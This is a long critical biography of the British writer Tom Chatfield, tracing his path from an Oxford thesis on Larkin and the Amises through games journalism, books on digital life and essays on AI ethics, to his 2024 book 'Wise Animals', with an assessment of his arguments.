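# Tom Chatfield: from Oxford literary scholar to philosopher of technology

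## Oxford, Prospect magazine and work as an independent writer

Tom Chatfield (born 1980) is a British author who writes about digital technology and its effects on the people who use it. He took a BA, an MPhil and a doctorate at St John's College, Oxford, with a thesis dated 2006, and also taught there. By 2008 he was writing for Prospect, a London monthly of politics and ideas, and in 2010 he was its arts and books editor. That year he published his first book, "Fun Inc.", on video games. He later left the staff to work as a freelance author, consultant and speaker. He was a visiting associate at the Oxford Internet Institute in early 2017 and published his first novel in 2019. In 2023 he became chair of a British collecting society, which licenses the copying of its members' works and pays them the fees. He published "Wise Animals", on how humans and their tools have shaped each other,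 in 2024. He calls himself a "tech philosopher", his label for writing for the general public about what technology does to people and what they should want from it.

### A thesis on Larkin and the Amises

Chatfield took his Oxford doctorate (D.Phil.) in English Studies. His thesis, *Beyond realism and postmodernism* (Chatfield, 2006), is about 86,000 words long and is about the poet Philip Larkin and the novelists Kingsley Amis and his son Martin. St John's funded the work, and Valentine Cunningham, who had recently published a book on how literary theory had affected reading, supervised it.

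Chatfield thought the contrast critics usually drew between Kingsley Amis's realism and his son Martin's postmodernism was overdone. He argued that both Amises and Larkin treated literature as a public and moral act, and were looking for values that could serve a society which no longer had Christianity as its common moral language. But he also thought their fear that the twentieth century had discredited reason drove them into myths of a lost Eden and "deterministic simplifications". He criticised Martin Amis's novel "Yellow Dog" for explaining its characters by animal instinct. He also pointed out that Amis, in an essay on Saul Bellow, dismissed decline as a myth common to all ages and then wrote as though it had come true in his own.

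Technology is a minor topic in the thesis. Several pages deal with "Invasion of the Space Invaders", a 1982 book in which Martin Amis combined a guide to beating arcade games with an essay on what they do to players. Amis compared the games to pornography, as solitary gratification built to extract coins. Chatfield called the analysis prescient and pointed to a North American games market worth $12.6 billion in 2005. He also noted that Amis kept the critic and the fan in separate halves of the book, perhaps because he could not reconcile them. Chatfield was both a critic and a fan himself. In March 2010, in Five Books' *The best books on Computer Games*, he said he had played World of Warcraft, an online fantasy game with millions of players, since its test version, which dates from 2004, when he was probably working on the thesis.

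In his conclusion, discussing Kingsley Amis's survey of science fiction, he remarked that the relationship between technology and mind "might rewrite the basic contracts of society and morality". This passing remark does not amount to a philosophy of technology, but two attitudes do carry over into his later work. He distrusted the idea of inevitability, writing that Martin Amis took from his elders the sense "that nothing is inevitable about any era". He was also impatient with specialists who write for each other. Following Cunningham, he complained that literary theory had become a preserve of the academy, remote from the ordinary readers for whom it claimed to speak.

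In *Biography*, on his own website, Chatfield states that he taught at St John's, but he gives no dates or subject. The subject was probably English. The claim that he taught there rests on his own word.

### The Prospect years

Chatfield was still on the staff of Prospect in June 2010, when the magazine ran his interview with the fantasy writer Neil Gaiman and introduced him as its arts and books editor. Hachette's *Tom Chatfield*, a publisher's note from his freelance years, describes him as a former senior editor. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Tom Chatfield* lists him as an associate editor in 2017, a title that British magazines often give to regular contributors who are not on the staff. The exact dates of these posts are uncertain, and his current biography does not mention the magazine.

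Chatfield's early pieces for *Prospect* were about games. *Rage against the machines* (Chatfield, 2008) began with a World of Warcraft player known as Mogwai, who had played for more than 4,500 hours, at his peak over 70 a week, and had turned down $8,000 for his account after only brief thought. The essay then turned to the Byron report, the British government's newly published inquiry into the effects of electronic media on children. Chatfield thought the report gave a clear and rational basis for regulating games, but that the public argument had then fallen back into a quarrel between prophets of moral decline and evangelists for innovation, while the people who actually played went on playing. The columnist John Naughton quoted this passage in a blog post of the same title and called the piece "terrific". Eighteen months later, in *All the world is play*, Chatfield (2009) profiled Playfish,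 a company whose games people play with their friends, and acknowledged that this was also "a stupendously good way of making money".

Prospect's contributor page, *Tom Chatfield*, shows that in 2010 he wrote about the strategy game StarCraft, video games as art, that spring's "augmented" general election and the TED conferences, alongside the literary work his post called for. His interview *Neil Gaiman* combined literature and technology, beginning with the short story and soon moving to Twitter, blogs, publishers and copyright. Chatfield asked whether books became less definitive once readers could follow their authors online, and whether young writers now craved the instant applause that performers get. He wondered whether people would read and write differently "when words start to look disposable rather than golden". Gaiman was more cheerful and thought it an amazing time to be a young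 author, though he told of a novelist whose page count fell by two thirds after she joined Twitter. On piracy, he wanted to keep the right to withdraw his own work. That November, in *Do writers need paper?*, Chatfield (2010) asked what e-books would do to authors such as Lionel Shriver, who lived on publishers' advances and feared for them.

The most argumentative of the 2010 pieces, *The Shallows* (2010), is a short response in Prospect to the American writer Nicholas Carr, named after his book. Carr held that the internet was replacing the "linear mind" of the book reader with one that takes in information in quick, disjointed bursts. Chatfield shared some of the worry but rejected the vocabulary. He argued that life itself is linear, because time runs one way and everything happens once, and that every medium is an escape from this. A sculpture holds a moment still for a viewer to inspect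 at leisure, music and dance bring back what would otherwise vanish, and words carry a reader anywhere in time and place. On this account, the internet continues what writing began, with changes in agency (how far an audience can choose) and scale (how much there is to choose from).

The reply is elegant but does not quite answer Carr. Chatfield conceded that Carr was using "linear" in a different sense, and the change of definition does not affect Carr's claim that constant interruption damages the capacity for sustained reading. Chatfield half granted that claim in his last line, where he called it no wonder that people had trouble concentrating. His statement that new media "does not, fundamentally, change either why or how people use media" also comes close to technological neutrality, the view that a tool carries no values and only its use matters. He now rejects that view. In April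 2024 he told Cal Flyn, in *The best books on The Ethics of Technology*, that there are no neutral tools and that the tools people shape go on to shape them. The two statements can be reconciled if human needs stay fixed while tools alter the ways of meeting them, but in the 2010 article Chatfield denied a fundamental change in "how" people use media as well as "why".

### Making a living outside the magazine

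Chatfield began working on games before he left Prospect. Penguin Random House's *Tom Chatfield*, an author note from his time as arts and books editor, lists puzzle design and creative consultancy for online games companies. The clearest example is "The End", a game that the studio Preloaded introduced in November 2010, for which Chatfield was lead content designer and writer. Hachette names other clients from the period, including Google, the advertising agency VCCP and Mind Candy, the company behind the children's site Moshi Monsters.

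His profile at the Oxford Internet Institute shows that by 2017 his work had spread well beyond games. He sat on the advisory board of the Digital Government Review, which the Labour party had set up while in opposition to consider how a future government should use digital technology. He consulted for the design charity Shift on a video game meant to improve teenagers' mental health, a project that won money from Google's Global Impact Challenge, a grant scheme for non-profits. He researched digital learning for the medical publisher BMJ and the academic publisher SAGE, and advised the broadcaster ITV on the future of broadcasting. He also advised the firm Agathos Management on technology and media.

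Chatfield also joined the faculty of the School of Life, a London organisation that runs classes on how to live, and has been a guest on the executive leadership programme of Oxford's Saïd Business School, according to CrossKnowledge's *Tom Chatfield*. An agency books his speeches, and his venues have included a TED conference in 2010, the Cannes Lions advertising festival, the House of Commons, the Sydney Opera House and Google's headquarters.

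Much of this information comes from Chatfield himself, in the kind of biographical note that authors commonly supply and publishers and event organisers print. There is no reason to think the client lists are false, but they don't show how much work he did for each client. His current biography lists Google, the BBC and the UN as "past collaborators", which could mean a year's consultancy or a single afternoon. "The End" and the Labour review are more useful evidence because his role in each is stated.

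### What a "tech philosopher" is

Chatfield came to be called a "tech philosopher" some way into his career. The Institute of Art and Ideas' speaker page, *Tom Chatfield*, describes him as an "author and cultural theorist", and Hachette describes him as a "game writer and theorist". OxTalks' *Tom Chatfield* billed him as an "author and broadcaster" when he returned to Oxford in January 2016 to speak on what it means to be human in the digital age. His theme was already philosophical. According to the University of Oxford's *Tom Chatfield on Humans and Machines in the Digital Age*, he asked what it would mean to aim "beyond efficiency at lives worth living". He was being called a "tech philosopher" by the time he visited the Oxford Internet Institute a year later.

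Chatfield is a guest lecturer who makes his living outside academia. An academic philosopher of technology usually has a doctorate in philosophy and a salaried post, supervises students, and publishes in journals refereed by other philosophers. Queen Mary, University of London's *Articles by Dr Alex Baratta and Dr Tom Chatfield* describes Baratta as a senior lecturer at the University of Manchester, but Chatfield as an "independent scholar" and "philosopher of technology".

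The clearest example of the activity is his conversation with Flyn, who asked him for five books on the ethics of technology. He chose two by philosophers, Luciano Floridi and Carissa Véliz, and the others by a computer scientist, a developmental psychologist and a science journalist. He also brought in Kant, ancient myth and a science fiction novel. He described ethics as working out how people ought to act, given what biology, history and technology have taught them about themselves. That is work for a generalist, and a literary training suits it rather well. In his thesis he had also moved between novels, social history and moral argument, and had treated "how should one live?" as a question for everybody.

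Chatfield's range makes some of his claims less precise. In the same interview he said that real-world problems are "computationally intractable", by which he meant that some uncertainty always remains, and gave the example that no amount of calculation could find the perfect lunch. A referee would have separated three claims: that a problem may take too long to compute, that the facts needed to solve it may be missing, and that there may be no single best answer because people want several things that cannot be ranked on one scale. The lunch example supports the third, which is the only one he needs to argue that human life can be improved but never optimised. His argument would be stronger without the other two.

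### Advising the companies he criticises

Chatfield has worked for technology companies and also tells the public to be wary of them. He told Flyn that he had spent "quite a lot of time in the headquarters of tech companies", among very smart people who often have "quite narrow knowledge and incentives". He concluded that outsiders should worry less about the makers' intentions than about their blind spots and the readiness to chase profit at the expense of everything else. He proposed "virtuous processes", meaning regulation and governance that require a company to consider the wider consequences of a product and correct unforeseen harms.

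The case for consulting for technology companies, as Chatfield has done, is that he saw their blind spots at first hand and came away recommending regulation, which such companies are unlikely to pay a consultant to recommend. He was just as firm on surveillance. He said that unfettered harvesting of personal data takes away people's privacy and gives others power over them, an uncomfortable criticism for a company like Google to hear from a former collaborator.

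Still, he criticises practices in the interview without naming any company, and he did not say in what capacity he had been inside those headquarters. Clients would also find a charge of narrowness easier to accept than one of bad faith. The charge may still be right, since people who build a product often fail to see what it will do. In the Byron essay, he was already looking for a position between the alarmists and the enthusiasts in 2008, while he was still writing for a magazine. That makes it less likely that his moderation came from consultancy, though he was doing some work for games companies by 2010. Settling the matter would require knowing which companies paid him, for what and when, and the client lists show only which companies they were.

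## Books and columns on games and digital culture

### The case for games in "Fun Inc."

Chatfield published "Fun Inc.: Why games are the 21st century's most serious business" in January 2010. He wrote it largely for people who did not play games. That March, he told Five Books that critics of games were relying on a picture ten years out of date, and so were missing both what games had to offer and what was really dangerous about them.

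He argued first from the size of the industry and its audience. Lillington, in *Delving into the world of computer games*, a review for the Irish Times, repeats the book's figures: more than 350 million players worldwide, games in 65 per cent of American homes, and a global business worth $40 billion in 2008. The average player was 35, and among players in the United States, adult women outnumbered teenage boys by 33 per cent to 18. Lillington put the industry level with film, while an Independent review on Penguin's *Fun Inc* page put it comfortably ahead. The difference probably depends on whether film revenue includes DVDs and television rights or only cinema tickets. The figures show that games aren't only for teenage boys, but they don't show that games are any good.

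To explain why games appeal to almost everyone, Chatfield turned to play itself. In the Five Books interview he drew on the designer Raph Koster, who thinks games are above all about learning, and on "Homo Ludens", the 1938 study in which the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga argued that play is older than culture and helped give rise to it. On this view, people who dismiss play as unserious miss the point, because there is more to human life than work and survival. A particular game may still be good or bad for its players, since it can satisfy the desire for play in good or bad ways.

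Chatfield also thought games could be art, and that they were starting to compete with the most sophisticated work in other media as well as the crudest. Prospect's *Fun Inc* (2010) includes his line that the best games are "a trigger for discussion, reading and writing". He admired the city-management game SimCity for the complexity that grows out of its simple rules, and Portal for its script. Jacobs's review *Fun Inc* (2011), in the American Journal of Play, describes how Chatfield supported the argument with interviews. He talked to Alexey Pajitnov, the inventor of Tetris, about the game's mathematical difficulty, and to Richard Bartle, a pioneer of online worlds, about the hero's journey in myth.

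The most original part of Chatfield's case concerns economics. Players were paying real money for virtual goods that took hundreds of hours to earn, and he thought the value of a virtual sword was easier to trace than that of a financial derivative. A game's owner can record every transaction, change one variable and compare the results, which no government can do with a country. Kirkus Reviews' *Fun Inc* highlights a related problem he raised, the uncertain legal ownership of virtual goods in a trade that nobody regulated or taxed. He was right that game economies can be measured this way, but the results are harder to apply elsewhere, because players choose to enter a game, can leave when they like, and live under rules a designer wrote to entertain them.

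### Violence, addiction and the reviewers

Chatfield pointed out that only one of the twenty best-selling console games of all time featured real-world violence, and that the top three were gentle family games. *Nigel Warburton on Why Video Games Are Good*, a philosopher's review for the TLS, describes Chatfield's other evidence, which is that violent crime had fallen in the United States and the European Union over two decades in which far more people took up violent games. This is evidence against the large effect that critics had predicted, but it doesn't rule out a small one, since crime rates depend on many other things. Chatfield also quoted an opinion about upbringing that the crime figures neither support nor weaken, from the American judge Richard Posner, who thought that shielding children from all violent images until eighteen would leave them "unequipped to cope with the world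 as we know it".

Chatfield argued that compulsive play is usually a symptom of a wider disorder, a view Lillington found sensible. He told Five Books that people sometimes behave pathologically towards a medium, but that the cause is never simply that "X is bad for everyone". Plato worried about writing, and later critics worried about novels and television. These earlier false alarms are a good reason to be wary of panic, but they do not prove that the next alarm will be false.

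The reviewers mostly accepted these arguments but criticised how he made them. Lillington compared Chatfield to a mediator who turns out to be related to one of the parties, and regretted the lack of footnotes, which the book needed because it relies so heavily on figures and studies. Jacobs called the book "wide and shallow" and thought anyone with a passing knowledge of games would recognise the first three chapters, though he recommended it to outsiders. Kirkus preferred the passages on education and technology to the "philosophical tangents" about the importance of games to society, a more serious criticism than it sounds because the claim in the book's subtitle depends on those tangents.

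These four reviewers did not raise a stronger objection: even if compulsive players were already troubled when they started, a company that earns more the longer they stay has a reason to design for their weakness. Chatfield's account of addiction explains why some players are vulnerable, but it does not answer this objection because it does not cover what designers do about that vulnerability. He knew a good deal about their methods, as he showed in a talk six months after the book came out.

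### Seven ways to hold attention

In his talk *7 ways games reward the brain*, given at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2010, Chatfield (2010) said that players were spending about $8 billion a year on items that existed only inside games. He put this down to the "reward schedule". The makers of the biggest games had collected more than a billion data points about their players and used them to adjust the rate, type and intensity of rewards to keep people playing.

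His example was a quest to collect fifteen pies by killing small monsters. Each monster is in effect a box with unknown contents. Designers find that people stay interested if about a quarter of the boxes hold a pie. Every box also holds some small reward, one in ten has a good item, and one in a thousand has something superb. Players who have thirteen pies start to feel that the game is unfair and think of giving up, so the designer can raise the chance of a pie to 75 per cent. This shortens the whole quest only from 60 boxes to about 55 on average, but it gets players through the stretch where people quit.

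Chatfield drew seven ideas from such designs for use in schools, business and government, and Chatfield restated them on his website:

1. Show progress on one steadily rising measure. Students might have a profile that levels up with attendance and performance, in place of grades.
2. Set many long and short aims at once, so that people can choose between tasks.
3. Reward effort and don't punish failure. Someone who has failed then simply hasn't succeeded yet.
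4. Give quick, clear feedback. People find it hard to learn about pollution or global warming because the consequences are so distant from the causes.
5. Make some rewards uncertain, since a surprise excites people more than a prize they expect.
6. Present new facts in the moments when a raised level of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, improves attention and memory.
7. Let people collaborate and compete with others, whose company and approval are the greatest reward of all.

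Chatfield illustrated the last of these with EverQuest, an online game from 1999 in which it took up to 42 players to kill a dragon that left only two or three items worth having. The players invented a currency, "dragon kill points", which they earned by turning up and later spent in auctions for the items. They kept the accounts on their own website. The sixth idea was much more speculative, and Chatfield admitted that it was still at an early stage.

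The same design can serve learning or exploitation because it produces engagement, meaning time and effort, which is only as valuable as the activity. A pupil probably benefits from another hour on fractions, but another hour in a game that sells virtual swords benefits the company whether or not it benefits the player. Slot machines also use uncertain rewards. Even in a classroom, a profile that rises with attendance may teach children to focus on the profile. Chatfield wanted designers to point people towards "individually beneficial activities", but none of the seven ideas ensures that they will.

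In a 2025 episode of the podcast The Examined Life, *What myths are we telling ourselves about technology*, Chatfield said he had been aware when he gave the talk that the power of games "was very double-edged". He recalled saying that humans evolved to find certain things delightful and can now manufacture them, and then turned to junk food, junk information and TikTok.

His 2010 statements support about half of this. He told the TED audience that it could all "seem very sinister" and that there were "real concerns" about addiction, then moved straight on to the pleasures of company. In Prospect's *Talking to TED transforming engagement by learning from videogames*, he explained that the conference was about "the good news", so he had "tried to look beyond the understandable worries". He knew about the danger but chose to leave it aside. The talk also includes the remark about evolution,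 which he later turned into a warning. In 2010 he presented it as a promise that designers could build worlds to satisfy people's enjoyment of learning and solving problems.

### Wired and unwired time

After *Fun Inc.*, Chatfield wrote *50 Digital Ideas You Really Need to Know* and a short e-book on online activism. In *How to Thrive in the Digital Age*, a guide for the School of Life, Chatfield (2012) then asked how people could live well with always-on technology and looked at attention from the user's point of view.

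Chatfield started from Kaiser Family Foundation surveys of Americans aged 8 to 18. In 1999 they used media for about six hours and twenty minutes a day, and in 2004 for only two minutes more, which seemed to be the limit. By 2009 the figure was almost seven hours and forty minutes, or ten hours and forty-five minutes counting each device separately when they used several at once. Phones had let them use media on the bus and throughout the rest of the day. Chatfield concluded that being "wired" had become the normal waking state, and that people now had to plan for time without it. He gave the example of quiet carriages on trains, where passengers have to ask for the absence of digital media that they once took for granted.

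Chatfield thought neither wired nor unwired time was better. Wired time gives people speed, range and contact with thousands of others, while unwired time lets them think without an audience. On the latter he cited Lionel Shriver, who had described writing "with the crowd in your study" once readers could respond instantly. He warned that people who could not say "no" as well as "yes" to technology risked "turning its miracles into snares", and he suggested small changes: a morning without email, phones off at meals, a meeting in place of a twenty-message exchange.

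Chatfield's habits as a literary critic show in how he judged time online. He wrote that reporting an hour of "using Facebook" is like describing one's reading as two hours a day of "turning over pages". He argued that what matters is what a person learned, felt or communicated, and he wanted to discuss this in the "humanist vocabulary of feelings, ideas and values". This is a good argument against counting hours, although he began his own case for unwired time with a count of hours.

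Chatfield's TED talk helps to explain a weakness in this advice. An individual who tries to look at the phone less is up against people who have tested their rewards on millions of users. Chatfield did promise to discuss society as well as individuals, including the "contracts" of decent digital citizenship, but turning phones off at dinner does little to counter those rewards.

### Columns for BBC Future

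The BBC launched BBC Future, a science and technology site, in February 2012. Yong (2012) announced a column there that same week in *Will we ever…?*. Chatfield was also one of its first columnists, and in *Life:Connected for BBC Future* he described his column as a fortnightly look at the cultural and philosophical aspects of technology. British readers could not open it at first because of television licence fee rules.

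In his first column, *Computer programming*, Chatfield (2012) argued that everyone should learn to hack. He wrote that owning a computer had once meant understanding how it worked, and that "hacker" had been a term of praise for someone who could see through a system and improve it. Now the world was divided between those who understood the machines and those who depended on them. Learning to program would make a reader less credulous about software, but it would not reveal the odds on a company's server, so the division he described is partly one of access. In his lighter second column, he treated internet memes, from flying cats to parodies of campaign posters that appeared within minutes, as a form of wit and counted their layers of allusion.

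*Digital distractions* (Chatfield, 2013) began with Chatfield's experience of sometimes feeling a phone buzz against his thigh when he wasn't carrying one. In an American survey, 67 per cent of adults had felt such phantom messages. He connected this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's point that attention is limited and that people who run short of it fall back on snap judgements. He also drew on the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's fear that constant prompts reduce people to clicks and eyeballs. Most usefully, he reported that the technology company Atos planned to abolish email between its staff and that the carmaker Daimler offered to delete messages that arrived during holidays. These arrangements partly address the weakness in the 2012 book, because they change people's working conditions and rely less on their willpower.

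*The attention economy* (Bownds, 2016), a blog post, excerpts an essay Chatfield wrote at about this time. "We are all amateur attention economists," he wrote, "hoarding and bartering our moments". He also drew a comparison with the way corporations make food steadily more enticing, which he repeated on the podcast in 2025. The darker half of the argument he remembered making in 2010 was in print by then.

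### Words, paper and a thriller

Chatfield's doctorate in English shows most clearly in *Netymology*, a book about the origins of digital words. Hachette UK lists it as a hundred entries of 400 to 600 words, published on 28 March 2013. Some of the best examples in The Irish Times' *Netymology* show people making a strange technology familiar. Italians call the @ sign a snail, the Chinese call it a little mouse and Germans call it a spider monkey. Gamers say "nerfed" of anything that has lost power, because Koster compared the weak swords in Ultima Online to Nerf foam toys. Chatfield had already used a word's history as an argument in his column on hacking, where he treated the change of "hacker" from praise to abuse as a sign of a wider loss of understanding.

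Publishers Weekly's review *Netymology* (2016) found the book "staccato" when read straight through, and the format does limit it. Hachette promised that the book would reveal how the forces that shape language are "reshaping us". Word histories are good evidence of how people have changed language but much weaker evidence of how technology has changed people, and a 500-word entry leaves little room for other evidence.

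In 2015 he put the idea of unwired time into practice with *Live This Book!*, which readers complete by hand. People of Print quotes its manifesto, a call to give "undivided attention" to other people, to things that matter and to oneself. In the book, Chatfield offers it as an alternative to "weightless, disposable digital products". Unlike the systems he had praised at TED, a paper book cannot count a reader's efforts or adjust the next page to keep them going. The same year he presented *Has technology rewired our brains*, a Radio 4 programme in which he admitted to downloading the latest apps and feeling anxious about their hold on him.

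His first novel, "This is Gomorrah" (2019), is a thriller about Azi Bello, a hacker who works from a garden shed in East Croydon. An online friend sends him evidence that fifty Islamist fighters believed dead are alive under new identities, and an intelligence agent who has been watching him forces him to help her. The chase takes him to Berlin, Athens and finally California. Publishers Weekly's *The Gomorrah Gambit* (2019), a review of the novel under its American title, places a "superwealthy think tank" called the Existential Institute there. The novel was shortlisted for the Crime Writers' Association's thriller prize, according to Hachette Australia's *This is Gomorrah shortlisted for the CWA 2020 Ian Fleming Steel Dagger*.

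Crime Fiction Lover's *This is Gomorrah* quotes Chatfield's definition of manipulation, the novel's subject, as creating a situation in which "someone's only choice is to do what you want", even if they believe the decision is theirs. The definition could also serve as a hostile description of the pie quest, where the player decides whether to carry on but the designer has already changed the odds. The novel's characters all manipulate one another, and Chatfield leaves some of their motives unexplained. Cazabonne (2019), in *Book Review*, thought these gaps might be preparation for a sequel or a warning about what will happen if people don't use AI more thoughtfully.

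## How he came to write about AI, and what he argues

Chatfield first approached AI through the ethics of automation. In *Automated ethics* (2014), an essay for the online magazine Aeon, he asked when it is right for people to hand their decisions to machines. Suppose a car is programmed to avoid killing a bus full of children, even at great risk to its own driver. Should the driver be able to turn that setting off? A driver with half a second to react has little time for moral reasoning, but the engineer who programs the car has months, so a decision once made by instinct is now set as a policy. Chatfield thought automation was pushing old principles "towards breaking point". He began the essay with the French philosopher Paul Virilio's remark that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck, and he treated each accident as a chance to do better next time. He was still quoting Virilio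 to Flyn ten years later.

AI became his subject in March 2016, when Google's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go. In *Machines and minority rule* (2016), first published in The Guardian, Chatfield objected to how people interpreted the result. A game has a winner and a loser, so stories about it end in a scoreline, and readers then ask where the machines will win next. He called this the "usurpation narrative". He had earlier told a TED audience that schools should borrow the steadily rising score from games, so this was a change of emphasis. His objection doesn't change the fact that a machine had beaten one of the world's best players at a very hard game.

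### "There's no such thing as ethical AI"

Chatfield first made a general argument about AI in *There's no such thing as ethical AI*, an essay for OneZero, a technology site on the publishing platform Medium. The essay came out between September 2019, the date of an article he quotes, and 27 January 2020, when the blogger Roger Swannell linked to it.

He started with the ethical principles that Microsoft, IBM and DeepMind had adopted for AI, such as fairness, privacy and "meaningful human control". He welcomed them, but thought people were starting to treat such codes as recipes for automating ethics. The 2019 article had found that codes around the world were converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But they differed deeply over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they covered and how to apply them. Chatfield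 thought no amount of reasoning would remove these differences, because a libertarian and a believer in a strong state want different things. In his view, a machine cannot decide for people how much privacy to give up for security.

He concluded that the dispute was about politics rather than the machine itself. He argued that the powerful automated systems of the day already had purposes, namely shareholder value for companies like Google, Amazon and Facebook, and control for states like China. The industry's vocabulary made these purposes harder to see, so he translated "gig economy" as "insecure temporary employment" and "human cloud" as "cheap outsourced labour". He wanted codes that would let people question an AI's purposes and whether it needed to exist.

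Others were making part of this case. Some months earlier, Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) had counted at least 84 initiatives with statements of principle and warned that their agreement hid "deep political and normative disagreement". Much of the field later came to share this view. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) cites a review of two hundred such documents and describes ethicists, regulators and practitioners as increasingly disenchanted with them.

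Mittelstadt's explanation is better than Chatfield's, though. The AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are just as open to interpretation. Medicine has used them more effectively because doctors owe duties to their patients, share a professional history, have tested methods for applying principles, and answer to courts and professional bodies. AI developers had none of this to the same degree. If that is right, the trouble with the codes was mainly that nobody had to obey them, and a profession can function despite disagreement about values.

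The title also claims more than the argument supports. Chatfield reasoned that an ethical AI can't exist, just as a single agreed recipe for goodness can't. But people have no such recipe either, and some are still honest and kind. The lack of a recipe shows that nobody can make a machine good by giving it one, but not that a machine could never behave well or badly.

### Neither neutral nor inevitable

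Chatfield set out the theory behind these complaints in *Finding Virtue in the Virtual* (2021), an essay for the charity Perspectiva. He had come close to saying that technology is neutral in a 2010 reply to Nicholas Carr, but in this essay he rejected that view outright. He used the psychologist James J. Gibson's idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that an environment offers. In an example he took from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, a bow and arrow lets a hunter kill an animal or a human rival from a safe distance. Chatfield then imagined a town where everyone carries an assault rifle. Someone who thinks tools are neutral can only ask the residents to use their rifles responsibly, and has no way of asking what it is like to live there.

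A defender of neutrality might reply that an affordance is only a fact about what a tool makes easy, and that the values still come from people. Chatfield answers that a tool's makers choose one design over others, often with a good idea of what it will encourage, so they share responsibility for the result. This argument is convincing for a rifle or a social network, but less so for a hammer.

His other target was technological determinism, the view that technology drives history along a fixed course whatever people choose. The writer L. M. Sacasas calls this attitude the "Borg complex", after the cyborgs in Star Trek who tell their victims that resistance is futile. Chatfield thought it strange that people hold this view while also believing that tools are neutral, because neutrality implies that users freely choose what to do with tools and are responsible for it, whereas determinism leaves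 them no real choice.

Chatfield's example was Phil Libin, the chief executive of the software company Evernote, who tried Google Glass in 2012 and wrongly predicted that within three years he would find it "barbaric" to wear glasses that did not display information. Libin thought the product was so good that everybody would freely choose it, so its success was certain.

The two views do not always conflict. Someone could believe that smartphones were bound to spread and that each owner decides whether to use one for bullying or for calling a grandmother. They conflict only if determinism also means that technology fixes how people behave, as it does in Chatfield's definition. His more useful observation is that both views excuse the makers of technology, one because users act freely and the other because the outcome was inevitable.

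### The Fitbits at Oral Roberts University

The essay's main case comes from "Re-Engineering Humanity" (2018), by the law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger. In 2016 Oral Roberts University in Tulsa, Oklahoma, began requiring students in a physical education class to buy and wear Fitbits, wristbands that track exercise. Students had previously recorded their activity in journals, and the Fitbit records were more detailed, more reliable and easier to keep. People argued about consent and data storage until it was clear that the university had adequate safeguards, and then the debate faded.

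Frischmann and Selinger thought this accounting overlooked that a student who keeps a journal has to plan, remember and think about the day, while one who wears a tracker only has to keep it on. Chatfield added that a journal can be false, so a university that asks for one relies on its students to be honest, and they have to resist the temptation to invent a run. He used Vallor's phrase "moral labour" for this effort. Each method therefore implies an idea of a good student, either someone the university trusts to report on themselves or someone it monitors for their own convenience.

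Nobody in this case measured whether the journals made students more reflective, and some students probably filled in two weeks of exercise the night before the deadline. Frischmann and Selinger proposed that students wear the tracker and also write about its data. This compromise keeps the reflection but loses most of the trust that Chatfield cared about, because students no longer have to be honest about their exercise.

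Chatfield's next example has firmer evidence behind it, and one can see what is wrong in it without any theory of character. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some American colleges used software to watch students in online exams. It tracked their eye and head movements by webcam, recorded room noise and logged how often they moved the mouse or pressed a key. Some facial recognition systems treated students with darker skin as too badly lit to recognise. The software was also more likely to flag students as suspicious if they had disabilities, anxiety or a poor internet connection.

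### The case for virtue ethics

Chatfield wanted an ethics that could deal with both cases, and he chose virtue ethics, which starts from an account of good character and a flourishing life. He acknowledged a large debt to Vallor, whose "Technology and the Virtues" (2016) describes the present as a time of "technosocial opacity", when people cannot tell where their technology is taking them.

Chatfield argued that this uncertainty defeats the two main rivals, Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. Immanuel Kant told people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. A Kantian deciding whether she could want a world of constant recording would need to know who keeps the recordings and what they do with them, and nobody knows that yet. Utilitarians, who aim at the best outcome for the greatest number, have to predict outcomes. Chatfield found Peter Singer's argument for giving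 to effective charities compelling, but he thought utilitarian calculation starts only once people have agreed on what counts as a good outcome, and that the real ethical reasoning happens before then.

Virtue ethics, as he described it, relies less on the future. It treats flourishing as an activity that people practise over a lifetime with the help of role models, and allows for many kinds of good life. His account also gives weight to dependence, following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that childhood, illness and old age are as much a part of human life as the independence of healthy adults.

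Yet uncertainty is a problem for virtue ethics as well. Predicting whether a technology will make people more patient or more suspicious is no easier than predicting its effects on their welfare. The virtues are also as contested as the principles in an AI code. Chatfield's list of civic virtues includes justice and fairness, two of the words he had criticised as vague in the codes. A philosopher would also object to his calling the three theories "meta-ethics". That term usually refers to questions about what moral claims are and whether they can be true, while these theories are about how to act.

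These objections weaken his practical proposal less than his theory. The proposal was an early version of the "virtuous processes" he later described to Flyn, and rested on the point that good tools and good people are not enough. He gave the example of the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who as a student had to get her lighter-skinned roommate to stand in for her because a robot's camera could not detect her face. On a visit to Hong Kong, she found that a start-up's robot had the same fault because it ran the same generic software. She asked who writes the code, how they write it and why. Adding more dark faces to the training data would help with how the code is written, but not with who writes it or why, and the companies that already hold the most data are in the best position to collect more.

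*AI virtues* (2020), published at about the same time, also turns from principles to virtues, but focuses on the character of the individuals who build AI. Chatfield's version is more realistic about companies, where a decent engineer may have little say over what is sold.

### "Wise Animals"

Chatfield developed these ideas in "Wise Animals", which Picador published on 22 February 2024. In it, he argues that humans and their tools evolved together. He told The Examined Life that early human ancestors were using sharpened stones about three million years ago, long before Homo sapiens existed. Fire then let them get more calories from the same food, keep warm without thick body hair, and make glue to fix stone points to handles. On this account, the human body is partly a product of technology, and humans have never lived without it.

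The third part of the evidence is the length of human childhood. Babies take months to learn to sit up, and the front of the brain goes on developing into the twenties. Chatfield told Flyn that he took his explanation from the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, who argues that this long and helpless childhood evolved because it gave people time to learn, and so to make and improve tools. Gopnik calls children the species' research and development department. Such a long childhood only worked because adults were willing to care for children for years.

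Sharpened stones survive for millions of years, but traces of the earliest controlled fires are scarce and disputed, so it is hard to say when cooking began to change the human body. Still, the general claim that tools shaped human evolution is reasonably well supported. It refutes the idea that technology is an optional extra, but a determinist could accept all of it, since nobody chose the effects of fire on the body, such as the loss of hair. Chatfield needs more recent history to show that people have a choice, and he cites Los Angeles, which dug up a good public transport system to make way for cars.

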